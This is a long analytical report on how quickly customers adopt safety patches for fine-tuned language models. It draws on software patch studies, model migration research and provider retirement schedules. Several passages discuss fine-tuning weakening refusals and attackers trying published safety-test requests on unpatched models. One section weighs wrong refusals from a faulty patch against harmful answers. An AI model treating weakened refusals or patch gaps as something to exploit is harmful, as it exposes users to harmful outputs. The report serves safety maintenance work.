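| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 308 | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 53 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 85 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 113 | 97% |
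| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 105 | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 217 | 14% |

The late share was 13–14% for the Assistants API, the only retirement with a firm year's notice. With about six months' notice, it ranged from 59% to 97%. Across 13 retirements, the correlation between notice and lateness was −0.53, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Longer notice probably helps, but we can't tell how much from one case. The Assistants API was also an interface for building assistants, not a model, so developers had to rewrite code instead of changing a name, which may have made them plan ahead.

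A firm shutdown date may also affect how quickly developers switch. In the week after Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku shut down, developers made 25 times as many fixes as in a typical week beforehand. Google gave Gemini 2.0 Flash an "earliest" shutdown date and later postponed it. Developers moved off that model at a steady 23 to 29 changes a week.

Experience did not make developers more likely to make changes on time. In 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, 73% of the changes were late both the first time and afterwards, although the median delay after shutdown fell from 45 days to 22.

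The work was small for most applications. Those that only sent prompts to a model needed a median of two changed files and six added lines. Fine-tuned applications needed 14 files and 693 lines, but those figures come from only 62 cases, which Kim identified from their code. Much of the work in those cases presumably came from recreating the customization on a new base model. A safety patch for the existing version avoids that step, and if the patch is an adapter, installing it might mean adding one file and changing one line.

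That should make a patch quicker to adopt than a replacement model. But when a model is retired, every request to it fails after the shutdown date, so the developer has to migrate or lose the feature. A customer who ignores a safety patch sees no error. Many customers could easily take longer than the developers in this study did, and some will never install the patch.

The study also leaves out the least responsive developers. It could find a migration only if the developer described it and named the old model, so it includes few abandoned applications. GitHub's limits on search results also left the data incomplete for some of the busiest months. All the code was public, so companies with private code and paid support staff may behave differently.

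### How quickly people install software patches

Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, in *The Attack of the Clones*, measured how patches spread across 8.4 million Windows computers whose owners shared data with the security company Symantec. They followed 1,593 flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2012, in ten programs. On average across the programs, it took 45 days for a patch to reach half the vulnerable computers. The time varied greatly from one program to another:

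| Program | Days to reach half | Days to reach 90% | Share of updates that reached 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 15 | 246 | 93% |
| Firefox | 36 | 179 | 39% |
| Word | 79 | 799 | 50% |
| Adobe Reader | 188 | 219 | 13% |
| Flash Player | 247 | 689 | 5% |

The times are medians, and the third column includes only the updates that reached 90% during the study. Adobe Reader's 219 days is therefore the median for only its few most successful updates.

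Automatic updating helped less than one might expect. Versions that updated silently took 27 days to reach half the computers, compared with 41 days for those that needed the user to act. Both figures are below the overall 45, perhaps because the averages cover different sets of versions. Chrome had updated itself since its first version, yet it still took eight months to reach 90% of computers. Earlier research had found 97% of Chrome browsers up to date within 21 days, but it counted only browsers in active use, while Nappa and colleagues also counted copies that people had installed but rarely opened. A provider that measures adoption from live traffic would likewise miss dormant models.

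Slow adoption also gives attackers time. When someone published a way to exploit one of these flaws, typically no more than 14% of the vulnerable computers had the patch. If a safety patch is released with its list of test requests, attackers could likewise try those requests on models that don't have the patch yet.

Patches take longer still when they pass through several companies. Google publishes Android's security fixes every month. Phone manufacturers then adapt and test them, mobile carriers approve many of the resulting updates, and users accept them. Jones, Yen and colleagues (2020), in *Deploying Android Security Updates*, followed this process from August 2015 to December 2019 and put the delay from manufacturers and carriers at 24 days. Phones that don't get monthly updates can wait longer. *Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates* examined 567,000 update records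 for 904 devices in 98 countries and found that timing differed notably between manufacturers, device types and regions. Research cited by Nappa and colleagues found a median delay of 30 to 40 weeks for flaws in Android's core and device drivers.

A patch for a customized model can pass through a similar chain. The base model's developer writes it, a cloud company tests it on its own servers, and the customer tests it again on their own task. If each waits for the one before to finish, the delays add up. The developer could shorten the total delay by giving the cloud company and a few customers an early copy to test at the same time.

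The latest figures on urgent software patches look contradictory at first. All three concern flaws that attackers are known to be using:

| Source | What it measured | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Qualys | From detecting a flaw on a system to closing it there | 9 days |
| Verizon | From detecting a flaw to fixing it fully | 43 days |
| Moody's | From public disclosure to a fix | 87 days |

The first comes from Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, written for the security company Qualys, and the second from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). The third is from a Moody's study described by Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*. The medians differ at least partly because they measure periods with different start and end points. For example, an organization might fix a typical computer nine days after finding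 the flaw on it but take six weeks to fix the last one. If the flaw had been public for weeks before anyone scanned for it, the time from disclosure to the last fix would be even longer.

A provider that reports an adoption time should state when it started counting and whether it counted until a typical copy was patched or until the last one was. For safety, the last copy often matters more, because people looking for a weakened model need only one.

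Adoption has also slowed. Verizon's median was 32 days a year earlier, and the share of these flaws that organizations fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%. According to Abbasi, 35% of cases were still open 28 days after the US government listed the flaw as exploited, up from 27% the year before, and about 9% had no near-term prospect of a fix.

### Why customers wait

Organizations are slow to patch partly because they have too many flaws to fix and too little time, according to Verizon researchers quoted by CyberScoop. In the Qualys data, cases involving known exploited flaws rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Organizations closed more of them than ever and still fell behind. A safety patch for a model would join the same queue, and often the same few people would handle it.

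Many customers will not know that a patch exists. In *Do Developers Update Their Library Dependencies?*, Kula, German and colleagues (2017) studied 4,659 active Java projects on GitHub and the libraries (ready-made code) they relied on. The researchers contacted 64 projects that still used a library version with a published security flaw, and developers from 16 replied. Eleven of the 16 had not known about the flaw, and most of those updated once the researchers told them.

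Other developers had decided that the flaw didn't affect them, for example because they used the library only in tests. One subscribed to security warnings but rarely read them, and was busy with features that customers had ordered. Others had too few people to check that the new version worked, or thought the job belonged to someone else. Sixteen volunteers can't show how common each reason is, but any of them could apply to a company with a customized model.

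In a few cases, the work required to adopt a fix visibly affected how many projects adopted it. A compatible minor update fixed a flaw in the commons-beanutils library, and the number of projects using the faulty version fell from 19 to 11 in about nine months. To avoid a flaw in another library, commons-httpclient, developers had to move to a redesigned successor, and the number of projects using the faulty version rose from 165 to 209 after the warning.

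Developers also tended to keep old library versions when no security flaw was involved. Across 2,736 library versions, an average of 81.5% of the projects that had used an old version at its peak were still using it when the study ended. This average is not the share of projects that ignored a security patch.

Better warnings would probably help with some of this. Kim points out that a retirement notice goes to the email address used to create the account, which may belong to a contractor who has left. Kim also notes that some developers learned of a retirement only from an error message. A host can put the warning in the model's responses and logs, where the people running the application will see it. For downloaded models, the software that loads the weights could check for a patch at startup, if the customer lets it connect to the internet.

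### What the lag does to a release schedule

Suppose that half the customers who have not yet installed a patch do so every 30 days. This is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Thirty days is a plausible figure, since earlier studies of internet servers cited by Nappa and colleagues found half-lives from 6.3 days to between 20 and 30. After t days, the share of customers with the patch is

share = 1 − 2^(−t/30)

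This gives 50% after 30 days, 75% after 60 and 87.5% after 90. When the provider releases the next patch, the share running the newest one drops back to zero. If releases are T days apart, the average share over time is

average = 1 − 30 × (1 − 2^(−T/30)) ÷ (T × ln 2)

where ln 2 is about 0.693. For monthly releases (T = 30) the average is 28%, and for quarterly releases (T = 90) it is 58%.

Quarterly releases seem to do twice as well, but the comparison is misleading, because the newest quarterly patch is usually older. A customer who is one monthly patch behind may have more recent repairs than a customer who is fully up to date on the quarterly schedule. It is more useful to follow a single repair from the day the engineers finish it. Suppose they finish on a random day, and each patch includes all the earlier repairs:

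| | Monthly releases | Quarterly releases |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the next release | 15 days | 45 days |
| Average time from release to installation | 43 days | 43 days |
| Average total | 58 days | 88 days |
| Customers with the repair 90 days after it is finished | 82% | 58% |

By this measure, monthly releases are clearly better if customers install them as quickly as quarterly ones. But a customer who tests every patch has three times as many to test, and may start skipping some. If that doubled the half-life to 60 days, only 58% of customers would have the repair after 90 days, the same as on the quarterly schedule. The choice of interval therefore depends on how customers respond to more frequent patches.

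A single half-life is also too optimistic about the slowest customers. If Chrome's 15-day half-life had held throughout, its patches would have reached 90% of computers in 50 days instead of 246. A mixture of quick and slow customers fits that pattern better. Suppose 160 of 200 customers have a half-life of 15 days, and the other 40 have a half-life of 300 days:

| Days after release | Unpatched, if all have a 30-day half-life | Unpatched, with quick and slow customers |
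|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 77 |
| 60 | 50 | 45 |
| 90 | 25 | 35 |
| 180 | 3 | 26 |

A provider that checked only the first month would think the mixed group was doing well. But after six months, almost all the unpatched models belong to the slow customers, and releasing patches more often would help them little. The provider would do better to contact those 26 owners directly, if it knows who they are, starting with those whose models are open to the public.

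## Moving a customized model to a new base version

Eventually the provider replaces the base model. The new version may refuse harmful requests more reliably, but releasing it doesn't make customized models built on the old one any safer. A fully fine-tuned model is a separate, modified copy of the old weights, so it doesn't change when the base does. A host that stores adapters separately could load them onto the new base, but the customer trained them on the old weights, so they may work badly with the new ones.

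The customer's change also still contains whatever weakened the refusals. In the earlier two-weight example, training lowered the refusal weight by 1.6 for customer A and by 0.4 for customer B, and a drop of up to 0.2 did no harm. Suppose the refusal weight in the new base is 0.3 higher. B's model would then be only 0.1 below the old base and would refuse again, but A's would still be 1.3 below it and would not. At best, a better base might restore refusals in the least damaged models.

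The owner of a customized model has three choices:

| Choice | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the new base | The training data, and a new base that the provider allows customers to fine-tune | The training weakens the refusals again |
| Carry over the weight difference | Both base models' weights, in the same shape | The customization works only partly, or the model breaks |
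| Keep patching the old base | A host that still runs it | The host retires it, and every old version needs its own patches |

### Carrying over the difference

The second choice is a single sum:

new customized weights = new base + (customized weights − old base)

If a weight was 0.50 in the old base and 0.58 after the customer's training, the training added 0.08. If the same weight is 0.47 in the new base, adding 0.08 gives 0.55 in the moved model. This calculation needs no training data and very little computing time.

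Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried this with two releases of Llama. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 8B Instruct on about 15,000 examples in each of three languages, then added each change to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The scores are percentages on a multiple-choice knowledge test in each language, on which guessing would give about 25%:

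| Model | Malagasy | Sinhala | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old base | 23.1 | 23.3 | 30.8 |
| Old base, customized | 30.8 | 29.0 | 43.2 |
| New base | 27.6 | 33.0 | 27.7 |
| New base with the old change added | 32.3 | 32.3 | 43.2 |

In Turkish, the moved model kept all of the customization. In Sinhala, the unmodified new base did better than the old customized model, so there was no reason to carry anything over. The Malagasy scores are too close to guessing to show much. The comparison also doesn't include Llama 3.1 retrained on the same Turkish examples, which might have scored higher than the moved model.

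A carried-over change contains only what the old training taught. Lin and colleagues also added the changes from the developer's own instruction training of Llama 3.0 to the base version of Llama 3.1, which had no instruction training. The result followed instructions slightly better than the official Llama 3.1 Instruct (83.3% against 80.5%), but it solved only 29.9% of competition maths problems, against 50.3%. It lacked the improvements that the developer had made to the later training.

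### When the sum fails

The method works badly if the two bases differ too much. Lin and colleagues showed this with snapshots of one model, OLMo 2 7B, from different points in its original training. They fine-tuned each snapshot on the same 220,000 maths examples and added the resulting changes to the final snapshot. The final snapshot scored 65.5% on school maths problems without any fine-tuning and 75.5% when fine-tuned directly.

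| Where the change came from | Score after adding it | Score after further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the first stage of training | 19.6% | 78.6% |
| Middle of the first stage | 17.3% | 78.7% |
| End of the first stage | 70.3% | 78.8% |
| Middle of the second stage | 77.1% | 77.2% |

The change from the nearest snapshot worked slightly better than direct fine-tuning, but the changes from the two earliest snapshots ruined the model. Weak models also gained less from carried-over changes. The snapshot from the end of the first stage reached 39.8% with the best one, compared with 60.4% after direct fine-tuning.

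Lin and colleagues explain the failures in terms of linear mode connectivity. Two models have this property if blending their weights in any proportion produces a model that also works well. This suggests that, as a rough check before moving any customer's model, a provider could average the weights of the old and new bases and see whether the resulting model still gives sensible answers.

The last column of the table matters for customers who still have their data. Even when the sum performed very badly, fine-tuning it further gave a better model than starting from the new base alone, and in fewer steps. However, none of these tests measured refusals.

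Moving a customization between separately trained bases is harder. The units in a neural network have no fixed order. If an engineer swaps two units in one layer and swaps the matching connections in the next, the network gives the same answers. Two separately trained networks therefore tend to do similar work in different positions, so a change meant for one unit in the old base will alter an unrelated unit in the new one.

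Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, reorder the customer's change to fit the new base. Their method has three steps:

1. Pair up the attention heads (parallel parts of a layer that relate pieces of the input to one another) in the two bases. The method compares their singular values, which stay the same however the rows and columns of a matrix are ordered.
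2. Match the individual units within each pair of heads, and in the other layers.
3. Rearrange the customer's change in the same way and add it to the new base.

They tested this on CLIP, a fairly small model that links images and text, using two versions with the same design and different training data. The figures are accuracy in per cent, calculated from the gains and losses they report:

| Task | New base alone | Plain sum | Reordered, then added |
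|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 49.0 | 41.4 | 54.0 |
| Textures | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.7 |
| Traffic signs | 43.4 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| House numbers | 46.0 | 24.0 | 49.6 |

Reordering prevented the damage but recovered little of the customization. The old customized models scored well above 95% on every task except textures, so the moved satellite model regained only about a tenth of the lost accuracy. On four text tasks, the gains were 2.5 to 6.5 points. When Rinaldi and colleagues used ten labelled examples per category to adjust the strength in each layer, the gain on house numbers rose to 10.5 points, but the model was still far worse than the old one. A provider could match the two bases once and reuse the result for every customer, but customers would be unlikely to accept such a large drop in accuracy.

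In *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026), some of the same researchers extend the idea to models whose layers have different widths, by matching the models' internal activations instead of their weights.

### Moving an adapter

An adapter can load on a new base without any error and still perform worse. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters on how 19 people tag films, then copied the adapters from Qwen3-4B to a refreshed release with the same layers and vocabulary. Accuracy fell by 7.2 points, and the models got 23% of their previously correct answers wrong. That is about five times the 4.7% negative flip rate of the help-desk patch described earlier.

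The adapter does not load at all after a larger upgrade. Between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3.5-2B, Qwen's developer cut the number of layers from 28 to 24, replaced three-quarters of the attention layers with a different kind, and expanded the vocabulary from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000, so many of the adapter's matrices have no counterpart in the new model.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied smaller updates in *ReLoRA*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B further on biomedical papers, then product reviews, then computer science papers, then news, and attached the original adapter after each stage. The model always performed worse than it had with the adapter on the original base, but better than with no adapter. It performed best after the fourth and final stage, so the number of updates is a poor guide to how much of an adapter's benefit will be lost.

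They then used the old adapter as a starting point for retraining. Their method first searches for the best mixture of the old adapter and the base model's own update. In sorting newsgroup posts, simply adding the two gave 35.6% accuracy, while the best mixture gave 77.2%. The method then trains briefly, at first keeping the weights close to this mixture. The whole process prepared adapters up to 8.9 times as fast as the methods they compared it with.

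Speed matters to a host with many customers. Xu and colleagues report that ordinary retraining takes about four GPU-hours per adapter. The provider in the earlier example, which hosts 1,000 adapters on one base, would need about 4,000 GPU-hours for every new version. At the best speed they report, it would need about 450 GPU-hours.

### Retraining without the original data

Retraining is the most dependable choice for the customer's task. In the film-tagging study, the retrained models scored 2.3 to 2.4 points higher than the old ones on two upgrades between Qwen generations. But retraining requires the customer's examples, and some customers will have deleted or lost track of theirs.

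Those customers can use the old customized model as a teacher. In Chen and colleagues' method, the old model labels a set of inputs, and a new adapter learns to give the same labels. When the method used up to 128 saved film descriptions per person and none of the original tags, the new models scored within 1.7 points of models retrained on the tags. For headline writing, where the answers are free text, retraining on the real examples worked better.

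Copying the old model could also copy its weakened refusals. A customer should give the old model only ordinary task inputs, and take the refusals from the new base or another safe model. The new model needs the full set of safety tests however the customer makes it.

A customer whose model runs on a provider's servers needs to run its saved inputs through the old model and keep the answers before the provider shuts that model down. Even if the provider's terms do not allow training on these answers, the customer can compare them with the replacement's answers to see which ones change.

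### Whether the patch can move too

Some evidence suggests that a safety patch can still work when moved to another model. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) describes a small change to the weights that strengthens refusals along one internal direction. The researchers swapped these directions between Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, and each model became safer with the other's direction. The 14B model did better with the 32B model's direction than with its own. The swap was possible only because the two models use internal vectors of the same length.

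*Constitutional adapters* (2026) trained safety adapters on a model from before its instruction training and moved them to the instruction-trained version. The moved adapters did about as well as adapters trained directly on the later version against fixed attacks and repeated single attempts, but they seemed less able to resist attacks spread over several messages. A provider that tested the moved patch only on single requests would have missed this difference. *SafeGene* (2026) proposes a safety adapter that providers can reuse within a family of models of the same design, but the method adjusts the adapter's strength in each layer for every model it repairs.

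None of these experiments moved a patch from one release to the next together with a customer's change, as a provider would need to do. There is also little reason to move a patch rather than rebuild it. Li and colleagues trained their patch for an 8-billion-weight base in about 21 minutes, and the provider has to test the results either way. Passing the tests on the old base is no evidence about the new combination, because the base and the customer's change are different, and possibly the patch is too.

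The third choice, staying on the old base, avoids all this work for a while. The old version's developer does not have to help with the patch, since Arif and colleagues were able to train a prefix on answers from a safer model of a different family. But the work of patching grows with the number of old versions. A provider with customers on four bases has to build four patches and run four sets of tests each time it finds a new problem.

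### Version numbers and compatibility

Customers would find these decisions easier if version numbers showed how disruptive an upgrade would be. Many software developers use semantic versioning, which gives each release three numbers, such as 2.4.1. The first number increases when a release makes changes that can break programs using the software (a major release), the second when it adds features without breaking anything (a minor release), and the third when it only fixes bugs (a patch).

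Developers often break these rules. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) reports that Raemaekers and colleagues found at least one breaking change in 35.7% of minor releases and 23.8% of patch releases in Maven, the main collection of Java libraries. Ochoa and colleagues repeated the study with different data and methods in *Breaking Bad?* (2021). They found breaking changes in only 20.1% of releases that were not major, and the share fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018. Newer figures for the programming language Rust are lower still. *CratesBump* (2026) found that at least 14.9% of the minor releases and 8.7% of the patch releases it checked broke the public interface.

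Ochoa and colleagues found that breaking changes in software libraries affected only 7.9% of the programs using those libraries, because most programs never use the part that changed. Customized models are unlikely to avoid the effects of a base model update in the same way, because nearly every request passes through weights that retraining has changed.

The closest parallel in ordinary software is a behavioural change, where a program still runs but gives different results. Such changes make up 68.1% of the breaks in npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, and are hard for automatic tools to detect. The Qwen3 refresh was a break of this kind, because old adapters loaded normally but then gave different answers. In npm, 57.8% of the breaks that showed up in practice came from packages the developer had not chosen directly. A customer who fine-tuned somebody else's customized model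 has a similar problem, because the base can change two steps away.

Model releases have much weaker conventions than software releases. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) examined 52,227 language models that came from 299 base models, and found 148 different ways of naming releases. Neither the name nor the documentation mentioned 40.87% of the changes to weight files. When developers separated major from minor versions, the major ones had more changes on average (31 against 10), but the kinds of change did not differ significantly. Ajibode and colleagues suspect that developers often choose version numbers arbitrarily.

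Under software versioning rules, almost any change to a base model's weights would count as a major release, so stricter numbering might not help much. Providers could help customers more by testing a sample of old adapters on the new base and publishing the share of correct answers the adapters lose. A customer who saw a figure like 23% would know to plan for retraining.

### Retirement dates

How long a customer can put off the move depends on the host. OpenAI has set the tightest schedule. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would shut down on 14 January 2027, together with all their fine-tuned versions. It will stop accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on 6 January, so a model trained on the last possible day will run for little more than a week. As of 4 December, Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026)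 still listed the January shutdown.

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but customers cannot transfer their fine-tuning to it. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that they have no OpenAI base model left to retrain on. They can write a better prompt for the new model or take their data to another provider.

These customers also got only three months' notice, although OpenAI's shutdown page commits the company to at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. The page gives no reason for the shorter notice. OpenAI may be relying on that exception, or it may be treating its older models like specialized variants, for which the minimum is three months, but both explanations are guesses. When it announced an earlier round of shutdowns in 2026, in an email that a forum user posted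 as *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI said it wanted "to improve reliability and simplify model selection". This doesn't explain why it would shorten the notice. Three months is also well below the 158 days that the developers in Kim's study typically took to move after an announcement. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

Microsoft retires customized models in two phases. It first stops new training on the old base and later stops running the models that customers have already made. These are the dates in a mid-2026 schedule from Microsoft, beside OpenAI's:

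| | GPT-4o (August 2024) and GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops running fine-tuned versions | 14 January 2027 | 14 January 2027 |
| Microsoft retires the base | 1 October 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| Microsoft ends training for existing customers | 1 April 2027 or later | 14 April 2027 or later |
| Microsoft stops running fine-tuned versions | 1 October 2027 | 14 October 2027 |

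Microsoft's customers therefore get almost nine months longer. They should check the dates again, because Microsoft has already changed some of them. As of February 2026, it planned to stop running fine-tuned GPT-4o on 31 March 2027.

OpenAI's customers have probably missed the chance to switch to Microsoft. They cannot download their fine-tuned weights, so they would have to retrain on Microsoft's copy of the same base. Microsoft allows training after the base retires only for existing customers. On its schedule, new customers lost access to GPT-4.1 training on 14 October 2026, the day OpenAI gave its notice.

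Google goes further than the other two by offering to move the model for the customer. Google Cloud's *Method* documents a function called rebaseTunedModel. The customer names an old tuned model and can change the tuning settings, and Google creates a version on a newer base. This looks like an automated retraining job rather than the sum described above. The documentation covers moves from Google's older Bison models to Gemini, and from Gemini 1.0 to 1.5 and above. Google had retired all the models named there by the end of September 2025, so the function may be of little use today.

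Google Cloud typically announces a stable model's retirement date when it releases the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was released on 17 June 2025 with a retirement date of 17 June 2026. Google blocks new tuning one month before the retirement date. Customers can at least plan the move to the next model before they pay for the first customization.

Open-weight models have no retirement date of their own, but the companies that host them set dates for withdrawing them. Microsoft scheduled Llama 3.1 8B, the model used in many of the experiments described here, to leave its service in June 2026. A customer with a copy of the weights could run the model on its own machines or upload it to another host, for instance through Amazon Bedrock's import service. The customer could then stay on the old base indefinitely, but would have to find and install its own patches.

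### Two explanations for OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in steps. In May 2026 it shut out organizations that had never used the service, and in July it shut out those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. In an email to developers quoted by the software company Tessl, OpenAI said that newer base models such as GPT-5.5 were "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models". If so, many customers can get what they want by prompting a base model instead of fine-tuning it. That would be good for safety, because an unmodified model keeps its refusals and needs no repair.

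The other explanation is that customers still need customized models and that OpenAI is leaving the maintenance to Microsoft, Amazon and customers who run open-weight models. tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model to a private copy of somebody else's software, which the copy's owner has to rework whenever the original changes. In a forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asked whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted.

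There is little evidence on usage. The most specific figures come from Microsoft's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), which reports that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of the two models. That is more than two billion tokens per customer on average, so at least some companies rely on these models heavily. But the post appeared in February 2026, two months before GPT-5.5 came out, so it cannot show whether the newer models have reduced demand. Microsoft's figures and OpenAI's explanation may also both be self-interested, since Microsoft sells fine-tuning and OpenAI is giving it up.

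The experiments support each explanation for different tasks. In Sinhala, the new Llama without any fine-tuning beat the old customized model. In Turkish it scored 15.5 points lower, and in the film-tagging study a new base that had not learned the user's habits lost 12 to 15 points. These models are small, and larger ones may need less customization. A customer whose old model is due to be retired should first test the unmodified new base with a good prompt. If it performs well enough, there is no weakened model to patch.

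## Deciding how often to patch

A customer who keeps a customized model until its base model is retired may be offered several safety patches, and has to decide when to install each one. A patch installed on the first day may have faults that nobody has found yet, but the model keeps giving harmful answers until the customer installs it. System administrators have faced the same choice for decades.

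### The trade-off

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, compared two expected costs. Installing a patch t days after its release costs some labour, plus the cost of recovery if the patch turns out to be faulty. Leaving it out risks a break-in. An administrator should install the patch as soon as

p_fail(t) × cost of recovering from a bad patch + cost of installing ≤ p_breach(t) × cost of a break-in

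Here p_fail(t), the chance that the patch has a fault nobody has noticed by day t, falls as other people install the patch and report problems. The chance of a break-in by day t, p_breach(t), rises as attackers learn about the flaw. If installing costs almost nothing and a break-in costs C times as much to clean up as a bad patch, the rule becomes p_fail(t) ≤ C × p_breach(t).

To estimate p_fail, the researchers examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public catalogue of software flaws. Of these, 24 had no patch and 112 did. Vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of the 112 patches, or 18%, which Shostack, a co-author, rounded to about one in six in a mailing-list post. Three of the replacements were also faulty. The median time until someone announced a problem with the 20 bad patches was 17.5 days, and the longest was 500 days.

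The curve of fault reports flattened noticeably at about 10 days and again at about 30, so Beattie and colleagues suggest patching at one of those two points. They acknowledge that twenty faulty patches are too few to determine these times precisely. They also could not measure p_breach, which depends on the site.

They add in a footnote that if everyone followed their advice to wait, waiting would be much less effective, because nobody would find the faults. A staged release deals with this by letting the provider choose who gets the patch first.

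### A worked example

Suppose that installing a safety patch at once carries an expected cost of 10 from undiscovered faults, and that this cost halves every week as other customers find them. Suppose also that the unpatched model's harmful answers cost 0.25 a day. The units are arbitrary. The expected cost of installing after t days is

10 × 2^(−t/7) + 0.25 × t

| Days waited | Patch faults | Harm while waiting | Total | Total if harm costs 1 a day |
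|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 0.8 | 8.2 | 10.4 |
| 7 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 12.0 |
| 14 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 16.5 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 30.5 |

The total is lowest when another day's waiting saves exactly as much as it costs:

10 × (ln 2 ÷ 7) × 2^(−t/7) = 0.25

This gives t = 13.9, or about 14 days. If the harm is 1 a day, the customer should patch at once, because waiting saves only 0.99 a day even on the first day.

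Beattie and colleagues place the best time to patch where the two cost curves cross, but it is safer to choose the time that minimizes their sum, because the two times can differ. With harm at 0.25 a day, the curves cross at 12 days, where the total is almost as low as at 14. With harm at 1 a day, they cross at 5.7 days, where the total is 11.4, so the customer would have done better to install the patch immediately.

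If a temporary filter cuts the harm from 1 a day to 0.1, the best delay rises from zero to about 23 days. But the filter also blocks harmless requests. If that adds 0.3 a day to the harm, the best delay falls to about nine days.

Waiting also helps less with a customized model than with ordinary software. Other customers can discover that a shared adapter makes models refuse questions about medicines, but not that it has damaged one insurer's claims summaries. Suppose 6 of the 10 units come from faults that only this customer would notice. Only the other 4 shrink with time, so the best delay falls from 14 days to about 5. Even with that delay, the total is 9.7, barely better than patching at once. The customer would gain far more by testing the patch on its own cases.

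Nobody seems to have published measurements of these inputs for customized models, including how much a faulty safety patch costs its users, how quickly customers find the faults, and what share of the faults is common to many customers. The cost of harmful answers is also unknown, because providers can count them but have no agreed way to price them. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later built a more detailed economic model of patch timing in large organizations, but using it would require even more of these missing numbers.

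A provider can sometimes decide without them. The help desk from the earlier examples gives about one harmful answer a day. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the patch makes it refuse 5% of its 100,000 harmless requests a month, and that the host would notice and roll back within three days. A faulty patch would cause about 500 wrong refusals, so the expected number is 25. If waiting a week halved the chance of a fault, it would avoid about 12 wrong refusals but allow about 7 more harmful answers. Waiting would make sense only if a harmful answer did less damage than about two wrong refusals, which seems unlikely.

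This result depends heavily on the three-day rollback. If the same fault lasted a month, the expected number of wrong refusals would be 250, and waiting a week would avoid 125 of them, so a customer who can't roll back quickly has a better reason to wait.

### Whether attackers leave less time now

The advice to wait 10 or 30 days dates from a time when attackers had to write most of their tools by hand. The US government now assumes attackers work faster. On 10 June 2026, its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave civilian federal agencies three calendar days to fix, disable or disconnect systems with the most serious flaws. Hackers' use of AI was part of the reason, according to *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026).

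The directive also requires agencies to consider real-world risk when choosing what to fix first, whereas they used to rely largely on severity scores (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). The Taiwanese outlet iThome lists the four questions they must ask (陳, 2026, *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*). Agencies must ask whether the public can reach the system, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether it would give them full or only partial control. Depending on the answers, the agency has 3 days, 14 days, 60 days or until the next upgrade to fix the flaw.

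This shows what officials fear, but it doesn't measure how much time AI saves an attacker. According to figures from the security company Checkmarx, quoted in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026), the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 840 days in 2018 to under two days. The figures come second-hand from a consultancy's blog, and a fall that large may partly reflect changes in what people count.

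### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP, the language behind some 70% of websites, is a more detailed case. In 2024, researchers found several bugs that nobody could exploit, so the bugs went unfixed. In 2026, a team called Calif developed working attacks with help from AI. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes the months of private coordination that followed, in which the largest web hosts received the fixes before everyone else. The public patches came out on 21 October.

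News of the two flaws leaked a day before the scheduled release, according to *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that someone had already tried to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the patches came out. Nobody has established whether that attacker stole the details or found the flaws independently.

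Accounts of the outcome changed from week to week:

| Date in 2026 | What was publicly known |
|---|---|
| 22 October | Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked |
| 26 October | There was no known public report of a successful attack on a real target. A researcher had recorded 35 break-ins on a decoy server set up to be easy to attack |
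| 29 October | The security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Another company, Dream, reported 24 compromised firewalls |
| 23 November | A newly reported flaw reopened the same route of attack |

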